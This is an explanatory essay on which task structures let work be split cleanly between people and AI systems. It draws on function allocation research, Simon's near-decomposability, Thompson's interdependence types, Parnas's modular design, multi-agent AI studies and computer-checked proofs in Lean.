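# Which task structures allow a clean division of labor between humans and AI

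## What it means to divide a task between a person and a machine

Dividing a task between a person and a machine means giving some parts of it to the person and the rest to the machine, which today is often an AI system. Human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, has examined how to make this division since 1951, under the name function allocation. Most of the debate has been about what people and machines each do better, but jobs also differ in how easily they can be divided. Some are hard to divide however capable the person and the machine are.

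### One trip, split two ways

Suppose Ana uses an AI system to help plan five days in Lisbon in May with her partner. She gives it the dates, the airport, a budget of 2,000 euros, and the fact that her partner cannot manage stairs. The system finds flights and a hotel, plans each day, and sends back an itinerary with prices and links. Ana checks that the total is within her budget and that the hotel has an elevator, then pays. She doesn't need to know how many fares the system compared. If the hotel has no elevator, the mistake is the system's if she mentioned the stairs and hers if she forgot to.

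Now suppose that Ana picks the hotel herself while the system books the flights and plans the days. This split works badly because the choices depend on each other. The price of the hotel reduces the money left for flights, a late landing makes a hotel far from the airport a poor choice, and the plan for each day depends on where the couple sleeps. If Ana changes hotels, the system has to redo the daily plans, and if fares change, Ana has to reconsider the hotel. If the trip ends up 300 euros over the ceiling, nobody can tell which side overspent, because neither had a separate budget. Ana could fix this by setting a hotel budget and choosing a district in advance, but she would then give up some good combinations, such as saving on a flight to pay for a better room.

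Both versions consist of much the same steps. A step is the smallest unit of work one cares to consider, such as comparing two fares. A subtask is a part of the task, made up of one or more steps, that one worker, human or machine, takes on. The interface between two parts is everything that passes between them and the agreed form in which it passes. When the system plans the whole trip, the interface is a page of requirements going one way and an itinerary coming back. Ana's page is also a specification, a statement of what the subtask must deliver, and she can judge the result against it. The state of the work is its condition at a given moment, including which seats are on hold, what Ana has paid for, and which hotels have been ruled out. A state is legible if someone new to the work can read it quickly and correctly. Legibility matters most at a handover, when work or control passes from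 one worker to another.

So a division is clean when each side can do its part without following the other's work, the parts fit together, and anyone investigating a fault can trace it to one part. Cleanness is a matter of degree. Even the better of Ana's two arrangements becomes less clean if no itinerary fits under 2,000 euros, because the system must then ask her which requirement she would relax.

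### Parts, cases and joint judgement

Both versions of Ana's trip are divisions by parts, in which the person and the machine do different subtasks of the same job. A travel agency might prefer to divide by cases. Its AI system would handle every request for a return flight and a city hotel from start to finish, and a clerk would handle complicated trips, such as a honeymoon with four stopovers. No trip would then change hands partway through, but the agency would have to decide how to sort the requests. In joint judgement, the clerk and the system both assess the same itinerary, for example whether the connection in Frankfurt is too tight, and the agency has to reach one answer from the two assessments.

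The word "collaboration" covers all of these, so writers easily apply evidence about one arrangement to another. Studies of human-AI teams, for instance, have often found that the team does worse than the better of its two members alone, particularly on decisions. That finding is relevant when both parties judge the same case, but much less so for an agency that gives each whole trip to either a person or a machine.

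Trip planning has also been used to study dividing a task by parts. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the AI leads and calls on the person when needed, with explicit limits on what goes into each call and what comes out. The software breaks the trip into subtasks small enough to carry out, then decides for each one whether to act or to ask. It asks when the person has an ability the AI lacks, holds information such as a private preference, or has the authority to approve something. In the experiment, 16 people planned trips and 16 outlined stories. Each worked once with this system and once with a conventional one, in which the person led and used the AI as a tool. The AI-led system improved performance and, where the AI had the advantage, lowered the workload people reported. However, the experiment varied whether the AI could call on the person and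 did not compare good and bad places to divide the task.

Hand-and-brain chess divides a task in a questionable place. One partner, the "brain", names a type of piece, and the other, the "hand", chooses a move for a piece of that type. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, had 21 members of a chess club play this way with Maia, an engine trained to predict human moves and set to the strength of an intermediate club player. Participants chose their role on every turn. Over more than 1,100 choices, they mostly stayed in the role they had, and the moves that followed a switch were weaker on average. Switching may not have caused this, since players may have switched in positions that were already difficult. In interviews, many players said that naming the piece gave them more control, although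 either role leaves half of the turn to the partner.

A narrow interface is evidently not enough to make a division of labor clean. Nargund and colleagues describe the two subtasks as clearly separable, and in form they are, since only one word passes between the player and the engine, but the division does not meet the definition above. A player who says "knight" usually has a particular knight move in mind, and the engine may choose a different one. If that move then loses a rook, there is often no good way to say whether the mistake was in calling for the knight or in where it went, because the call made sense only as half of a plan that the engine did not have.

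### Fitts's list and the levels of automation

Human factors research started from what people and machines could each do. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report for the US National Research Council on the future of air navigation and traffic control. He and nine co-authors wanted a general way to divide responsibility between people and machines, and part of their answer was a list of eleven comparisons between the two. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list, which is paraphrased below.

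| People surpassed the machines of 1951 in | The machines of 1951 surpassed people in |
|---|---|
| detecting very faint light or sound | reacting fast to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| perceiving patterns of light or sound | repetitive, routine work |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant when it matters | deductive reasoning, including computation |
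| inductive reasoning | doing many different things at once |
| judgement | |

Taken literally, the list assigns everything in the right-hand column to machines and the rest to people. Later writers nicknamed it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". But the original text said that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and recognized that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might also affect the decision.

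Fitts and his colleagues were sensibly cautious about future machines. Their 1951 report stated that nobody had built a machine that reasons inductively, but by 2011 de Winter and Dodou could cite machine learning as an example. They also cited computers that beat people at chess and, under some conditions, at recognizing faces. In 1962 Fitts himself called the listing exercise "trivial and somewhat misleading", and in the same article he gave an argument that undermines any permanent list. If psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could build a machine from the model. By this reasoning, a function that only people can perform is one that nobody yet understands. De Winter and Dodou answer that the list explicitly reserves some abilities, including induction, as human and beyond mechanical description, but this is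 hard to reconcile with their own examples of machines acquiring such abilities.

The list has a more serious gap for dividing work, which is that it compares people and machines one function at a time and doesn't cover how the functions connect. De Winter and Dodou concede this omission and several others, such as changes over time and differences between individuals. A machine might be better at finding flights and a person better at choosing hotels, but dividing the trip planning that way could still be a mistake.

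Half a century later, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave designers a finer scheme for deciding which functions to automate and how far. An influential earlier scale had ten levels, and more automation always meant less human control. The 2000 model instead has four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic. A booking assistant might gather and rank fares on its own, leave the choice entirely to Ana, and pay only after she presses a button. A single scale could not show that the assistant is highly automated in acquisition and analysis, not automated in the decision, and partly automated in execution.

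The four stages are convenient places to divide a task, but separating analysis from decision has a drawback. Someone who decides from a machine's ranking must either trust it or recheck the fares. Parasuraman and colleagues note more generally in their abstract that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can require new coordination from the operator.

### The objection from changed work

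Two years later, Dekker and Woods (2002) made that concession the center of an attack on the whole approach. *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* argues that methods of this kind assume substitution, the idea that a machine can take over a function and leave the rest of the job unchanged. In their view, the real effects of automation are qualitative. It transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a table of who does what describes a job that no longer exists once the machine is in use. They want designers to ask how to make people and automation get along. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the criticism to the field's origins, arguing that human engineering also tried from the beginning to make people perform more reliably, like the machines it compared them to.

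Ana's case illustrates Dekker and Woods's point. After two years of leaving fares to the system, she no longer knows what a reasonable flight to Lisbon costs. Her remaining subtask is still to look over the itinerary before she pays, but it has become harder. The 1951 report similarly warns that pilots may lose their skill in manual landings if they routinely use automatic equipment. It also urges great caution in assuming that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it breaks down, because a controller cannot decide well in an emergency without having understood the traffic shortly beforehand. The report that introduced the list therefore already described a good part of the problem, as de Winter and Dodou rightly insist.

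Everyone in this dispute agrees that automating part of a task changes the work that remains. They disagree about whether comparing people and machines function by function is still worthwhile. De Winter and Dodou think it is. In their view, the list is an approximation that captures the main pattern in automation, which is that machines take over the functions they perform better. They argue that theories of human-machine teamwork identify many things a designer should consider, but are hard to test and do not specify whether to automate a given function. They also cite a 1997 review that found practitioners used the list and its variants more than any other method.

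De Winter and Dodou defend the list only as a theory that explains how designers have already allocated functions, and they state that it is not meant to guide engineering decisions. A designer can nevertheless use it to rule out plainly hopeless assignments, such as having a person watch a gauge for nine hours without a break, before considering how the remaining parts of the job depend on each other. Researchers still find the approach worth testing. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, studied function allocation in a physical task that a human and a robot carry out together and that requires controlling both position and force.

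### Capability and structure

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two questions: who could do a part of the task (capability), and whether that part can be separated from the rest (structure). Structure depends on how much each side needs to know about the other's work, however capable they are. Fitts's list covers only capability. Dekker and Woods object largely on structural grounds, arguing that the parts of a job depend on one another through the person who does them, so removing one part disturbs the others.

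A task can have a clean boundary without anyone able to do the work, and it can have capable partners without a clean boundary. In hand-and-brain chess, both partners can name a piece and move it, but the boundary between naming and moving is poor because they have to guess at each other's plans. Suppose instead that Ana asks in January whether it will rain in Lisbon on the fourteenth of May. The boundary is clean, since the question is self-contained and anyone can check the one-word answer on the day, but no human or machine can do the work. A stronger forecaster would help Ana, whereas a stronger chess engine would still leave the partners guessing.

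The system of Tang and colleagues also calls on a person for information or authority, which complicates this a little. Only Ana knows about her partner and the stairs, and only she may spend the money, so certain steps remain hers no matter how capable the AI becomes. But that does not make the boundary around those steps clean. She may discover that she hates early departures only when she sees one on the itinerary, so she cannot give the AI all her preferences at the start, and the two have to go back and forth.

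A task's structure can also be partly designed. Ana's fixed hotel budget made the split workable by removing a connection between the parts, though it lowered the quality somewhat. Connections are best removed where they are already weak. Herbert Simon called systems with such weak connections nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each part but weak between parts.

AI capability has meanwhile been rising fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures it by the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put this horizon at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR's update of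 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended the measurements to much longer tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The exact horizons depend heavily on how the human times are estimated, but the doubling time hardly does (ErnestScribbler, 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). Progress is less even on work that is harder to check. When models designed evaluations for METR, its staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that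 at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those in OpenAI's data on its own research work and 41 times those in Google's. As horizons lengthen, an AI system can take on more of a task, including connections between parts that were previously split between it and a person. When the system plans Ana's entire trip, it has to resolve the conflict between hotel and flights itself. Ana still provides her page of requirements and checks the result before paying, but both now have to cover five days instead of one fare.

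## Separable parts, and what happens when parts interact

Most jobs have parts that are linked, as Ana's hotel and flights are, but a division of labor can still work despite some of these links if they are weak. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, worked out in 1962 what counts as weak.

### Rooms, cubicles and watches

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagines a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within any one room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ from each other. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

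Simon describes the building with a table that gives the rate of heat flow between each pair of cubicles per degree of temperature difference. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is zero or very small. He calls this pattern near-decomposability. In the short run, each part of such a system behaves almost independently. In the long run, the parts affect each other only through their overall condition, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens next.

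The long-run property is the useful one for dividing work. Two workers with nearly decomposable parts still have to exchange information, but a summary is enough. Whoever books Ana's flights needs to know the hotel's price and district, but not its breakfast menu.

Simon also uses a parable to explain why systems made of stable parts are so common. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts that hold together on their own, joins ten of these into a larger one, and makes the watch from ten of the larger ones. When the phone rings, he loses only the assembly he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus eventually loses his shop.

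Simon supposes a 1% chance of interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, and estimates that Tempus then takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. He combines three ratios. Hora must complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), and Tempus only one. Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work per interruption and Hora about five, a factor of 20. Tempus finishes only about 44 of every million watches he starts, while Hora finishes nine in ten of his assemblies, so Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each success. Multiplying 20 by 20,000 and dividing by 111 gives about 3,600, which Simon puts at roughly 4,000.

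The right answer is about half that. Let q be the chance of adding a part without interruption, here 0.99, and let E(n) be the average number of parts a watchmaker has to add, including those he loses, before he completes a run of n. He must first complete n − 1 parts and then add one more, and with probability 1 − q the phone rings at that point and he starts from nothing. So E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + (1 − q)E(n). Since E(0) is zero, this works out to

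E(n) = (q⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − q)

For Tempus, with n = 1,000, the formula gives about 2,316,000 steps per watch. Each of Hora's 111 assemblies takes about 10.57 steps, for a total of about 1,174, so Tempus takes about 1,970 times as long. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper, reaches the same result and traces the mistake to the factor of 20, which compares only the work lost per interruption. It leaves out the time Hora spends on attempts that finish before the phone rings, which are most of them. Counting all attempts, Tempus averages 100 steps per attempt and Hora about 9.6, so the factor should have been a little over 10.

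Hora's advantage also depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of an interruption is one in 1,000 for each part added, Tempus needs only about 1.5 times as many steps as Hora. If interruptions are rarer than about one in 5,000, Tempus is faster, because Hora has 1,110 pieces to join and Tempus has 1,000. Building in separate parts therefore adds some work even when the parts fit perfectly.

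The parable has one worker per watch, so strictly it is about protecting against lost work. Saltzer points out that a hierarchy of parts also allows delegation, and gives the example of naming computers on the internet. One body hands out "edu", whoever runs "edu" hands out "mit", and someone at MIT can then call a machine "ginger" without checking whether the name is taken elsewhere. Hundreds of millions of machines get unique names this way, although nobody involved knows more than a few of them.

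Simon's example of a defective safe is closer to what happens when people or machines search for a solution. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion tries on average. But if each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 500 tries. Ten burglars could also take a dial each. If they instead had to split the list of combinations because there were no clicks, each would still need about 5 billion billion tries on average.

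### Adding up the links

One can write the same idea down for a task. Suppose the task consists of a number of choices, x₁, x₂ and so on, and its value is

V = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ gᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here fᵢ is what choice i contributes by itself, and gᵢⱼ is the extra value, positive or negative, of making choices i and j together, with each pair counted once. Suppose a person makes some of the choices and an AI system makes the rest. A crossing term is the gᵢⱼ for a pair with one choice on each side. If the crossing terms are always zero, each side can optimize its own choices separately, and the result is also the best for the whole task. If the crossing terms always sum to between −δ and δ, the result of working separately is at most 2δ worse than the best joint choice, because at worst the crossing terms add δ to the value of the best joint choice and subtract δ from the value of the separate one.

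Suppose a midnight flight is worth 100 euros to Ana and an evening flight 80, while a hotel across the city is worth 100 and one near the airport 90. Landing at midnight and then crossing the city costs her 60. If she chooses the hotel, the system chooses the flight, and each takes the better option, the total is 100 + 100 − 60 = 140. The midnight flight with the nearer hotel would have given 190. If crossing the city at night cost her only 5, the separate choices would give 195, the best possible total. So the split is clean when the interaction between the choices is small compared with what they are worth individually. Large interactions also make faults hard to trace. Ana's 60-euro loss can't be traced to either the flight or the hotel, since each was the best of its kind.

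The formula shows how a split can look cleaner than it is. If 1,000 choices are divided in half, 250,000 pairs cross the boundary, so even tiny terms can add up to a lot. The formula also leaves out interactions among three or more choices. Even a small overlap can have a large effect. In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, Paul Cilliers of the University of Stellenbosch calls the assumption of near-decomposability "a little optimistic", because the links that cut across a system's parts are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. A small flow of heat changes the next room only slightly, but one extra euro on Ana's hotel can rule out a flight that was otherwise affordable. Whether Cilliers or Simon is closer to the truth probably depends on the task, and it's often hard to know before trying.

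### Who has to wait for whom

A pair term gives the size of a link but not its direction. The organization theorist James D. Thompson dealt with direction in *Organizations in Action* (1967). According to Kamps and Pólos's *Reducing Uncertainty* (1999), he distinguished pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence, and three ways of coordinating: standardization, plan and mutual adjustment.

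Interdependence is pooled when workers proceed independently and someone combines their results at the end. A person and an AI system might each transcribe half of a set of recorded interviews. They need common rules, such as how to mark a pause, but neither has to look at the other's half. In sequential interdependence, one worker's output is the next worker's input, as when the AI transcribes an interview and a person then summarizes the transcript. They have to agree on the order and format, and a misheard name in the transcript will probably end up in the summary. Interdependence is reciprocal when each worker's output is an input for the other. If a person writes the words of a song and an AI system writes the tune, a new chorus may need a new melody, which may in turn need a shorter line, so neither can finish first however well they plan.

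*The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design* (Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati, 2020) describes how managers traditionally grouped closely connected subtasks and gave each group to one person, who could handle the connections alone. This was meant to leave only weaker links between jobs, but some strong ones always remained. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) records Thompson's view that organizations set up committees to handle the remaining sequential links, and task forces or project groups to handle the remaining reciprocal ones.

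This approach requires managers to know how the parts are connected before work starts. Raveendran and colleagues argue that this was reasonable when technology was predictable, but that much work now changes while people are doing it, so the links between subtasks are often not fully known in advance. In software, for example, two pieces of code can affect each other in ways that nobody notices until they run together.

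### Sixteen agents and one kernel

An Anthropic project in February 2026 went through several of these situations in two weeks. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, write a compiler from scratch. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can carry out, and this one was meant to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families.

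No agent was in charge of the others. Each had its own copy of the code and claimed a job by writing a text file into a shared folder, which kept two agents from knowingly taking the same job. When an agent finished, it merged its changes into the common version and deleted the file. A fresh session then began and used notes from earlier sessions to learn the state of the work.

At first the work was easy to divide, because the unfinished compiler failed many separate tests and each agent picked a different one to fix. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent worked on getting a different small open-source program, such as SQLite or Lua, to compile. This was close to pooled interdependence, although the agents were all changing the same code and often had to resolve conflicts between their changes, which they did themselves.

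Progress stopped when the agents reached the Linux kernel. The kernel has many source files, but compiling it produces a single program that either works or doesn't. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents no longer helped. A more capable model would presumably have fixed each bug sooner, but 16 copies of it would still have hit the same bug at the same time.

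Carlini got the work moving again by using GCC, a long-established compiler already known to build the kernel correctly. He wrote a test program that compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and only the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, an agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again, until it had narrowed the fault down. Because the agents were now working on different files, they found different bugs and could fix them in parallel.

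This procedure missed faults that appeared only when the new compiler built both files in certain pairs. Carlini does not explain the cause, but the code may have run out of working memory. The kernel sets aside a fixed amount of memory for calls from one piece of code to another. If the new compiler's output uses more of it than GCC's, and code in one file calls code in the other, there may be enough memory when the new compiler builds one of the files but not when it builds both.

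In the formula, each file's own term looks fine and all the damage is in the pair term. Faults like this are hard to find, partly because they seldom show up. If the new compiler builds a random tenth of the files, it compiles any given file in one build out of ten, but any given pair in only about one out of a hundred. The obvious search, testing half the files at a time, can also miss them. If eight files fail together because of the third and the seventh, an agent that tests the first four and then the last four will find that both halves work. Finding the pairs took delta debugging, which removes a few files at a time, keeps a removal only if the failure persists, and stops when no more files can be removed. Even when the search has found the pair, neither file alone is at fault, so assigning every file to a different agent would not settle who should make the repair.

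Splitting the work by file depended on having GCC, a finished and trusted compiler for the same language, whose output for any file could stand in for the new compiler's. Most jobs have no finished version to supply the missing parts. A team writing the first compiler for a new language, for example, would have had no equivalent of GCC.

Parts of the compiler also depended on each other in ways that no choice of files could remove. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini added automated checks to stop changes that damaged working code, but he could not fix several remaining faults because repairs kept breaking other things. The agents never produced small enough code for an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Their code was over 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that stage.

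Carlini had the agents write the compiler and spent most of his effort on the setup around them. He set the requirements and a few design points, found good test suites, wrote checks based on existing open-source programs, and added tests when he noticed the agents making a particular mistake. He gave some agents standing roles, such as merging duplicated code or keeping the documentation up to date. He also gave each agent a quick version of the tests, which ran a random sample of 1% or 10%. Each agent's sample stayed fixed, so it could tell whether it had broken something, and the samples differed between agents, so together they still covered everything. The agents were supposed to break the problem into small pieces themselves, and they did so well enough while the tests provided the pieces, but when work stalled on the kernel, Carlini had to find a new way to divide it.

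### Teams of agents on six kinds of task

Carlini's account covers one project and doesn't compare the team with a single agent working for longer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison on six benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. It tests nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each as a single agent and in four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In centralized teams, a coordinating agent hands out work and checks what comes back. In decentralized teams, the agents debate with each other. Hybrid teams combine a coordinator with some direct exchange between agents. One older model became unavailable before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations.

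| Benchmark | Kind of work | Average success of single agents | Change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Workbench | common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
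| PlanCraft | planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so the gain of 80.8% in financial analysis means that centralized teams succeeded on 63.1% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for the single agent. To see why the results for finance and planning differed so much, Kim and colleagues examined records of the agents' work. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news, another could read company filings and a third could assess the effect on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. In one of the planning tasks, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between the agents used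 up effort that should have gone into the task.

The researchers' complexity scores for the two benchmarks are almost the same (0.407 for finance and 0.419 for planning), so the planning tasks probably weren't just harder. A better rival explanation is that single agents did worse in finance, which left more room for improvement. Kim and colleagues do find that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. But single agents did equally badly on Terminal-Bench, where the best kind of team gained less than 2% and centralized teams lost 19%. Room for improvement is evidently not enough without parts that can be worked on separately. This argument is weakened because nobody measured separability beforehand, and the researchers inferred it from the records after seeing which teams had done well.

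The comparison is also fair only if teams and single agents get equal resources, since a team that thinks for longer would have an advantage. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum total number of rounds, so each member of a team got fewer rounds and a single agent got proportionally more. They put the average budget at 4,800 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt for both single agents and teams. But centralized teams seem to have used more tokens than single agents, since they succeeded about equally often but had only about a third as many successes per thousand tokens. Perhaps the budget excluded some of the messages between agents. In any case, communication under a fixed budget leaves a team with less for the task itself, and a team without that limit might lose less on the planning tasks.

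The study also found that teams of agents amplified errors, though this is less alarming than it sounds. Independent teams, where nobody checked the agents' work before it went into the answer, amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams, where the coordinator checked it.

These figures, drawn from records of the agents' work, estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on about 53%, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. Checking by a coordinator did help, since centralized teams failed only about as often as single agents. But error amplification did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams.

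They also fitted a statistical model to predict how well a given configuration would do. On configurations held back from the fitting, it accounted for about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). A simpler model, with 4 parameters instead of 20 and no information about coordination except the number of agents, reached 0.360, so detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated added almost nothing. The full model was better at choosing between arrangements, and picked the best of the five for 87% of held-out configurations, but these came from benchmarks used in the fitting. It did poorly at predicting success rates on a benchmark that had been left out entirely, so the large contrast between finance and planning is better evidence than the equation.

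These results come from teams of AI agents, most of them made up of copies of one model. A team of copies cannot gain from giving each part to whichever member is better at it, because its members have the same abilities. A person and an AI system differ in what they know and can do, so dividing the work by ability may be worth some coordination problems where the parts meet. But a person takes far longer than an agent to read a message. The structure of the tasks is the same for people and agents. Either can read the company filings without the regulatory news, and neither can craft a wall before the materials are in place. We can't tell from this study how much a human-AI team would gain or lose from the same splits.

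### A simulation with a human in it

*Modelling AI-Human Collaboration as a Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) includes a simulated human worker. Each worker in the model makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, and the joint result is the average of the two workers' scores over 1,000 runs. The AI always has more decisions to make than the human. Both base each new decision on earlier ones, but the human gives recent decisions more weight, while the AI weights them all equally. These are assumptions about how people and AI systems think, and the model uses no data from real people or AI systems.

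In the modular version, the human and the AI work in parallel and neither affects the other. The joint score was highest when the AI had about five times as many decisions as the human and the human's part was simple. In the sequenced version, the second worker starts from some of the decisions the first has made. When the AI went first, the benefit of combining the two shrank as the human's work became more tightly tied to the AI's. The best results overall came when a human who had scored well went first and the AI continued from there. After a human who had scored badly, an AI that decided at random did slightly better than one that followed its rule. Sen and Jakkaraju conclude that organizations should be wary of always letting AI go first.

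The conclusion may be right, but the model gives it little support, because the result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. A worker's score is the share of decisions that came out as "yes", and the AI chooses "yes" if at least half of the earlier decisions it looks at were "yes". (The paper's worked example treats an exact half as "no", which contradicts this rule.) An AI that takes over from a successful human therefore starts with mostly good decisions and tends to repeat them. One that takes over from an unsuccessful human repeats the bad ones, so choosing at random does better in that case.

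The model is also a limited guide to divided work because its formula for a task's value has no pair terms. A decision is good or bad regardless of what the other worker decided, and the two workers are connected only because one starts from the other's decisions. The model can therefore represent a poor start, but not a good flight and a good hotel that don't go together. It also covers only parallel work and a single handover, which correspond roughly to Thompson's pooled and sequential interdependence. Sen and Jakkaraju leave repeated exchanges between people and AI, like those Ana's trip requires, to future research.

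## Stating what is asked for and what comes back

Even when two parts of a task barely interact, the workers have to exchange something, such as the price and district of Ana's hotel. What they agree to share and leave out determines how far each can ignore the other's methods.

### Parnas's two divisions of one program

Programmers faced this problem early, because large programs need many authors. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing the work on a small indexing program. The program takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and rotates each one by repeatedly moving its first word to the end. "Trains of Portugal" also becomes "of Portugal Trains" and "Portugal Trains of". The program then prints all the rotations alphabetically, so a reader can find a title under any of its words.

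Parnas expected most programmers to divide this program by stage. One module (a part of the program that one person or group is responsible for) reads the lines into memory, and others make the rotations, sort them and print them. Each stage works on tables that earlier stages left in memory, so every programmer has to know the exact layout of those tables, including that the characters are packed four to a unit of memory.

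Parnas instead gave each module a design decision to hide. Only the author of the line storage module needs to know how the lines are stored in memory. Code in any other module calls a function with the line, word and character numbers and gets the character back. Parnas then went through five changes that the program's owners might want.

| Change | Modules affected if divided by stage | Modules affected if divided by hidden decision |
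|---|---|---|
| reading a different input format | input | input |
| no longer keeping all lines in memory | all | line storage |
| no longer packing characters in fours | all | line storage |
| storing the rotations themselves instead of an index to them | rotation, sorting, output | rotation |
| sorting gradually instead of all at once | sorting, output | sorting |

Parnas points out that the finished program could be identical whether programmers divide the work by stage or by hidden decision, but the choice affects how much they must agree on before they start. Dividing by stage requires them to design the tables together, which is a large part of the job. They can start working separately much sooner if they divide by hidden decision, because they need to agree only on the names, inputs and outputs of some functions.

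This is one small program that a good programmer could write in a week or two, and Parnas says his judgment of which version is easier to understand is subjective. He also chose the five changes himself. If the index had to include pictures, a function that returns one character would be useless, and most of the modules would have to change in either version. So an interface protects the workers only from the kinds of changes its designer anticipated.

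A specification can also include too much. Parnas admits that his own rotation module specified the order of the rotations. Nobody needed this, and it ruled out a version that produced them already in alphabetical order. Ana would make the same mistake if she told the system to search airlines in a particular order when she only wanted a cheap flight.

Parasuraman and colleagues divide work into four stages (acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding and acting), so their division has the weakness that Parnas described. If the system ranks hotels and Ana picks one, any change in how it ranks them changes what she has to know to read the list. Giving the system the whole search, and Ana only the requirements and the result, hides more of the system's method from her. But Parnas warns that his information-hiding version could run slowly, because control passes between modules so often. When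 one of the modules is a person, each exchange could take minutes or hours.

### Computer-checked proof

Mathematics now has the cleanest known interface between people and AI. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A person writes the theorem as a formal statement, or takes one from Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that experts have vetted. An AI system looks for a proof by any method and returns it as code. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts the code only if every step follows from the rules. The person only has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and doesn't have to follow the proof or trust the AI system that wrote it.

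The largest test of this arrangement so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. People wrote the formal statement well before there was a proof, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding it to Mathlib. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI, as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

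Nobody could have read that much code in a day, but checking it took less than a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the same evening that all the files compiled and that an independently written checker had accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. Two tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof.

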